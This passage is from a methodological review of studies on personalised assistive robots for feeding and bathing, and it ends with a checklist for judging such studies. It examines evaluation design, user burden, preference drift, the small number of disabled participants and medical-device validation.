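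A study that tested only the conditions in the first two rows would report the same success in both cases. In case A, somebody else's profile does almost as well as the person's own, so the arm has probably learned something everybody likes, such as slowing down before it lets go of the mug. The engineer should add that to the default. In case B, the profile has to belong to the right person, so the arm has learned how people differ. In both cases, people did just as well by choosing from a menu, so learning is worthwhile only if it takes them less effort than the menu.

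The borrowed profile should come from someone with different wishes, because two similar users could swap profiles without noticing. Testing with a borrowed profile also shows how bad it is when the robot mistakes one user for another. Basu and colleagues included this comparison by having students experience rides in another participant's driving style, but none of the assistive studies below did.

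Average ratings can rise even when personalisation makes some people worse off. If ten users rate the default at 3.5, and learned profiles raise eight of those ratings to 4.5 but lower the other two to 2, the mean rises to 4. The welfare measures described earlier can summarise such results, but a plot with one point per person is easier to read. Small studies can miss the people who are worse off, just as they can miss a rare type. If one user in five is worse off, a study with eight participants has a 17% chance of including none of them, and a study with two has a 64% chance.

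### Learning preferences inside fixed limits

The feeding robot in *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) applies its safety limits before any preference, so if it has learned the user's preferences wrongly, the result should be annoying at worst. Before each bite, the robot chooses values for a list of variables, including where the plate stands, how the arm bends, which sauce to use and which signal means the user is ready. Fixed constraints rule out any combination in which the arm would hit something or could not reach the plate. Many combinations usually remain, and the robot chooses among them based on what it has learned about the user.

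For example, the robot scores each arm position from 0 to 1 by how much it blocks the user's view, and learns the highest score that the user accepts. If the user has accepted 0.3 and rejected 0.6, the limit lies between the two. When the robot is allowed to explore, it picks the option it is least sure about among those that meet every fixed constraint, perhaps a position that scores 0.45. The user may dislike the position, but the constraints still keep the arm from hitting the cup. This protection is only as good as the constraints, which engineers have to write by hand, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge.

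In an online test of the method, 60 people considered five meals, such as french fries alone or raw vegetables with a friend, in a fixed order. Before each meal, they compared two unlabelled sets of choices, one from the learning program and one from a version that never learned. They significantly preferred the learned choices at every meal after the first. The program also got steadily better at predicting which sauce and signal they wanted, and whether they wanted the robot to speak.

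This is good evidence that people differ and that the program learned some of the differences. The 60 participants gave 29 different sequences of sauces over the five meals. It is weaker evidence that anyone was better off, because the participants ate nothing. The version without learning had information that peanut butter would be odd with fries, but none about which sauce was most popular. If 70% of people want ketchup, always offering it suits 70% of them, so part of the measured gain may come only from learning the most popular sauce. One participant went on to eat the fifth meal with a real robot arm, which moved the plate and later a drink to keep the view clear.

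### Counting meals as well as preferences

Silver and colleagues also simulated a robot cooking with limited ingredients. It could always make some meal, but often could not make one that met the user's preferences, so task success and satisfaction should be reported separately.

| What the robot does with preferences | Meals served | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them when it can't satisfy them | 100% | 21% |
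| Always insists on them | 31% | 95% |
| Never learns them | 100% | 0% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would choose the robot that leaves its user without a meal more than two thirds of the time. The 95% presumably covers only the meals this robot served. If so, the robot served a meal the user liked on about 29% of all occasions (0.31 × 0.95), not far above the 21% for the robot that always served something.

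The opposite mistake is to report only whether the robot completed the task. A robot that always brings the mug by the wide path completes every delivery, but takes longer than user 1 wants. For each attempt, researchers can record both whether the robot finished the task and whether the user liked how it went about it. They should ask about failed attempts too, since some failures bother users far more than others.

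### Where people accept a robot's touch

Feeding mostly involves one point of contact, but a robot that washes someone in bed may touch several parts of the body at once. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that easing the pressure on one part can increase it on another. Their robot therefore learns which parts to protect first.

They began by asking 98 adults, 49 of whom reported a disability, where they would accept a robot's touch. Participants chose from 37 regions of the body. They chose the arms and hands most often and rarely the buttocks or genitals. The researchers then set a comfort limit for each region:

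comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose the region / how often they chose the most popular one).

If a region has a pain limit of 100 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular region, its comfort limit is 35 newtons. This gives a cautious starting point, but the force limit is based partly on participants' answers about where a robot might touch them, not how hard. Participants were also imagining a soft, human-shaped helper from a sketch.

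The robot adjusts these limits to the individual. When someone says that their stomach hurts a bit, the robot withdraws its arm and lowers the limit for the abdomen. Before continuing, it tries different orders of priority in a simulation of the same position, so that the person isn't subjected to the trial and error. In simulated bed baths with three kinds of user, this led to significantly fewer breaches of the comfort limits than a fixed order taken from the survey. The test rightly compared a learned profile with a shared default, but only on simulated users.

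Eight people without visible mobility limitations then lay in a bed while a real robot arm wiped one of their arms and one of their legs. The comparison this time was a rule that prioritised whichever body part was furthest over its limit.

| Average rating out of 5 | Simple rule | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

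Seven of the eight preferred the learned order. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time. The ratings suggest they mostly liked how well it cleaned. The robot was learning about comfort, but comfort ratings were already close to the top of the scale, so this study could hardly have shown a large gain. The survey shows that people differ, and the simulations show that the program can learn differences of the kind the researchers built in, but it is still unclear whether bathers are more comfortable.

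### Settings that users change themselves

Some users can tell the robot what they want. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and sorted their requests into 46 types. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it neared their head. Another had a tracheostomy, a breathing tube in the neck, and had to eat slowly. By the researchers' count, their system can handle 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' robot.

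Users type or speak a request, and a language model turns it into changes to named settings, such as the speed of picking up food, which can be low, medium or high. The program rejects any value outside the permitted range and lets the model add only three kinds of step: pausing, waiting for a gesture and moving back. It then reports the changes to the user.

Two users, both co-authors who had worked with the team since 2022, tried the system in their own homes over five days, with three test meals each. Both rated the robot above their professional caregivers for control and independence. These ratings are encouraging, but they reflect the benefit of having the robot. Nobody ate the same meals with the default settings, so the ratings do not show how much personalisation added. An occupational therapist compared the personalised and default versions and preferred the personalised one in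 all ten scenarios. But the therapist had invented those scenarios after reading a list of requests people make, so the result does not show how often ordinary users need to change the default.

In the meal-by-meal results, the robot picked up food on 58 of 64 attempts for one user (91%) and on 48 of 58 for the other (83%), though the two ate different food. Researchers had to intervene 18 times, at least once in every meal, so the users could not yet have eaten any of these meals without researchers present.

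Direct requests can also go wrong. One user asked to press a button at the end of a sip, and the language model, GPT-4o, applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well. The user corrected this after asking the robot several questions about its settings. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a study should still count how many attempts a user needs to get a change right.

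*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) gave users just one setting. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone on the throat pick up chewing, talking and head movements. A single model, trained on data from 14 people, uses these signals to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite. The fork advances when the prediction is below a threshold that the user sets. If the model predicts five seconds, for example, the fork moves at a threshold of six seconds but stops at a threshold of four.

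In recordings of people who had moved the robot with a button, a fixed threshold of six seconds matched their choices to stop or go 66.8% of the time. Using the best threshold for each person raised that to 70.0%. Even this small gain is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each person's threshold using the same recordings they tested it on. Most of the benefit seems to come from the shared model. In a later test, 15 people without impairments all used the middle setting. Thirteen of them ranked the method first overall, ahead of opening their mouths to signal for a bite and getting a bite every 45 seconds.

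Two people with motor impairments then used the system at home. One chose the most cautious of the five settings, the other chose the most assertive, and both liked the result. The person who chose the cautious setting never tried another, so we can't conclude that the two needed different settings. A few bites at the middle setting would have shown how much the choice mattered.

### The effort of teaching

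A profile also has to be worth the effort of teaching it. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* measured this with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen while an operator controlled its arm. Each participant then used three different methods to give preferences about speed, distance and notifications.

| Way of giving preferences | Average time | Completed |
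|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Comparing pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of 153 pairs |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* therefore gives a strong reason not to ask people with paralysis to compare every pair. It gives less reason to avoid comparisons altogether, because a program that chose the most informative pairs would need fewer comparisons.

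The questionnaire was the fastest. Participants found commenting less mentally and physically demanding, but on average it took slightly more effort and caused slightly more frustration. The researchers attribute this to one participant who was exhausted after just finishing the comparisons, and they report that the difference reversed without that person. The explanation is plausible, but someone who tires that easily is the kind of user the robot is for, so the results are worth reading both with and without that participant.

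Language models turned the comments into short decision rules, such as keeping a medium distance from the user except when approaching from the side. Participants generally agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged them safe and faithful to the comments. But nobody compared the rules with the questionnaire answers or ran them on a robot, so the study doesn't show whether people would like the resulting robot. It does show that a program can work out what people say they want, with much less effort than comparing every pair.

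As with a single question, teaching is worth more effort the longer the answer stays correct. In the cup example, a correct profile raises the value of each delivery from 0.7 to 1. If a minute of teaching is as unwelcome as losing 0.3 on one delivery, six minutes of comments make up for the effort after about six deliveries, and the full set of comparisons does so after about 112. A user whose condition changes every month may never reach 112 deliveries before the profile is out of date.

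Correcting the robot during use also takes effort. In a side study with 11 people, Madan and colleagues found that ten preferred describing their discomfort in words to naming a change in force. But each round of learning in simulation took about 52 seconds at first, falling to around 30. At the initial speed, a person who complained ten times during a bath would wait almost nine minutes in total.

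### Other company, other days

A profile that fits one meal may not fit the next. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to imagine eating out with a robot, using pictures a program generated from their descriptions. One participant would press buttons on a good day but want help choosing when tired. Some wanted the robot to introduce itself to their companions, and others wanted it to go unnoticed. Participants wanted it to respond to signs such as a shaking hand, but not to infer a diagnosis. The interviews show that people differ and that one person's wishes can change with company and fatigue. The interviews did not use a robot, so they did not test whether one could learn these preferences.

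The home meals gave more direct evidence. One user in Jenamani and colleagues' study had a companion sitting directly across from the robot, and asked for the arm to move back after every bite. The other needed a new signal because the usual one was an open mouth, which talking would have triggered. Padmanabha and colleagues saw the same problem in their larger group, and would have missed it if they had studied only solitary meals. All 15 participants found the timing appropriate when they ate alone and signalled by opening their mouths, but only 11 did in company.

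Testing over several days is useful because both people and robots change. In the home study, workload mostly fell from meal to meal, but practice alone could explain that. Researchers can separate the effect of practice from that of changes in the robot by repeating the default as well. If the default's score rises from 3.5 to 3.9 over a week while the learned profile's score rises from 4.0 to 4.1, most of the learned profile's early advantage came from people's unfamiliarity with the default.

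Preferences may also drift after the robot has learned them. In a simulation by Silver and colleagues, a robot that treated preferences as fixed got worse after each shift. One that discarded its old data whenever preferences changed recovered quickly. One that discarded its data on a schedule also recovered, but was less stable. A real robot won't be told when someone's preferences have changed, so occasionally asking them whether the settings still suit them may be the simplest remedy.

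### How few disabled people have used these robots

Most of these projects consulted disabled people, but very few disabled people used the robots that resulted.

| Study | Disabled people consulted or tested | Disabled people who used the personalised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported (one person used it) |
| Madan and colleagues | 49 | None reported |
| Jenamani and colleagues | 21 | 2 |
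| Padmanabha and colleagues | 2 | 2 |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | 10 | 0 |
| Kashyap and colleagues | 6 | 0 |

Padmanabha and colleagues' two participants appear to be the same people who took part in the earlier home study, since they had the same conditions and had already used that robot. They are probably better than most people at getting what they want from it. Working closely with two experienced users is a sensible way to design a robot, but it shows little about how a new user would manage in the first week with no engineer in the house.

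Other feeding studies have reached a few more people. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), six people with motor impairments used Nanavati and colleagues' robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Nanavati explains that laboratory studies test one component while keeping everything else constant, so they miss the variety of real meals. Personalisation helps most when meals vary, so laboratory studies may understate both its value and its problems.

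Recruiting is hard, and a trial with people without impairments is a reasonable way to find faults before asking more of disabled volunteers. But putting a non-disabled person in a wheelchair does not reproduce fatigue, spasms or years of experience with caregivers. It would help if laboratories shared a protocol, so that they could combine three users in each of five cities into one study of 15.

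### Validating many versions of one device

A robot that feeds or washes people may need approval as a medical device, depending on the country and the maker's claims about it. Kim, Lee and colleagues limited the number of policies in their simulated group models for this reason. Personalising a robot through its settings looks even harder to validate. The home feeding robot's pick-up skill has three speeds, a waiting time of 5 to 100 seconds and a choice of whether to ask for confirmation. Counting only whole seconds, that makes 3 × 96 × 2 = 576 combinations. Testing them all would take 172,800 trials for this one skill, at the earlier estimate of 300 trials each.

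The maker can test fewer combinations if it can argue that the risk is always greatest at one end of the waiting range. Testing only the two ends leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and 3,600 trials. The maker would then validate the permitted range once, and users could change their settings within it without a new trial for each profile. This is the main practical advantage of fixed limits, and it is lost if learning can change the policy itself.

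A setting within the permitted range may still be unsuitable for a particular user. High speed may be safe for most users but dangerous for the person with the tracheostomy. Some limits therefore have to be personal, and someone qualified should set them before learning starts. Jenamani and colleagues already use personal limits for head position, which their robot checks against each user's range of motion. They designed their safety checks to follow ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, but this is their own assessment, not a certification.

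The program that turns a request into settings needs its own tests because it can choose a permitted value that the user did not ask for. Short decision rules like those written for the users with paralysis help because a therapist can read them before the robot uses them. If a robot keeps learning at home, its maker also needs to record each change and be able to restore the last version that worked.

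### A checklist for reading a new study

- Do the results show that people differ, that the robot learned the difference, or that users were better off?
- Did the researchers choose a default that suits most people, or one that was easy to beat?
- Did anyone try another person's profile without knowing it?
- Could participants set the robot directly, and did they do any worse that way?
- Does the study report task success and satisfaction separately, and does satisfaction include the failed attempts?
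- How many people did worse than with the default, and did the researchers leave anyone out?
- How many participants have the disability that the robot is for, and did they use it, watch a video or imagine it?
- How long did teaching take, and could everyone finish?
- How often did a researcher step in?
- Did the researchers repeat the comparison on a later day, and with other people present?
- Which limits can learning never change, and who checked that they suit each user?
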